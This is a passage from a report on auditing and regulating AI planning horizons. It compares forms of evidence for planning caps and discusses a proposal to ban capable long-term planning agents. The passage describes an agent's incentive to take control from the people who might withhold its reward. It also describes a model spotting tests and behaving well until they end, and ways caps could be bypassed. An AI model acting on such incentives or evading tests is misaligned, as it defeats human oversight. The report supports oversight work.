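Researchers are working on stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that can produce a signed statement of which program it is running. If that program contained the thinking-token limiter and a fixed limit, changing either would also change the statement. A zero-knowledge proof would go further by proving mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output, without revealing the weights or the input. The readiness estimates in the table are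 Ansari's.

| Evidence | What it could establish | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts | How much the model wrote in each call | In use | The auditor has to trust the provider |
| Signed reasoning | That nobody altered the reasoning between calls | In use at Anthropic and Google | Outsiders cannot verify it independently |
| Trusted execution environment | Which program ran, including its limiter | Two to three years | None of the four providers offers it for calls to its models |
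| Zero-knowledge proof | Which model and calculation produced an output | Five to ten years | Far too expensive for the largest models |

Even perfect evidence about each call would leave out much of the planning, because a customer's outer loop runs on the customer's own computer and an operator can run a second, uncapped copy of the model elsewhere. To verify a cap on the whole system, an auditor would need access to every machine the system runs on.

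An auditor could work out a horizon set in training from the developer's records, if they were honest and complete. The training code shows the episode length, the reward calculation and the discount factor. There should also be records of how the developer chose among finished models, since that choice can lengthen the training horizon without appearing in the reward. The AI Act requires most providers to document their training process and to give the documentation on request to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models.

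The goal horizon is much harder to establish. No one has a reliable way to read it from the weights, and a model that recognised it was being tested might make the choices its testers wanted to see.

Trained horizons have one advantage for auditors, because weights don't change by themselves. After a thorough audit, the auditor can store a short digital fingerprint of the weights and later check that the provider is still running the same file. The findings about the model remain valid until someone retrains it, whereas a cap needs constant monitoring. The fingerprint helps less for open-weight models, because it identifies only unmodified copies and nobody has to show an auditor the modified ones.

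### Regulating the construction of long-term planners

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes that governments step in before anyone runs such a system. The proposal covers "long-term planning agents", which prefer one plan to another when they expect it to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. If such an agent pursues reward and people might one day withhold that reward, the agent has an incentive to take control away from them. Under the proposal, governments would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and would strictly control the resources needed to build them.

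They want a ban because they don't expect tests to find the problem. A capable agent could recognise a test and behave well until it was over, and a test that gave it a real chance to take control would itself be dangerous. This is a serious objection to relying on tests at the largest budget. Such tests can still measure an agent's abilities, but a good result would be weak evidence about its aims.

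The proposal could also cover planning caps. Holtman's agent with a small N is not a long-term planner, so a developer could lawfully build it. A user who then raised N far enough, by editing one number, might have built a prohibited agent. The same reasoning could apply to a far-sighted search program around a short-sighted network. A regulator would have to decide how many steps count as long-term and how capable an agent may be. Language models would be especially hard to classify, since many have no explicit planner or stated horizon.

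Control over resources would be hard to extend to people who start from downloaded weights. Ruiloba Portilla describes an international agreement, proposed by MIRI, that would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and any further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹, roughly 1/8,000 of the second limit. An agreement with limits this high could stop companies from building new frontier models, but it would not stop someone from retraining a small model that is already public or putting a longer-range planner around it.
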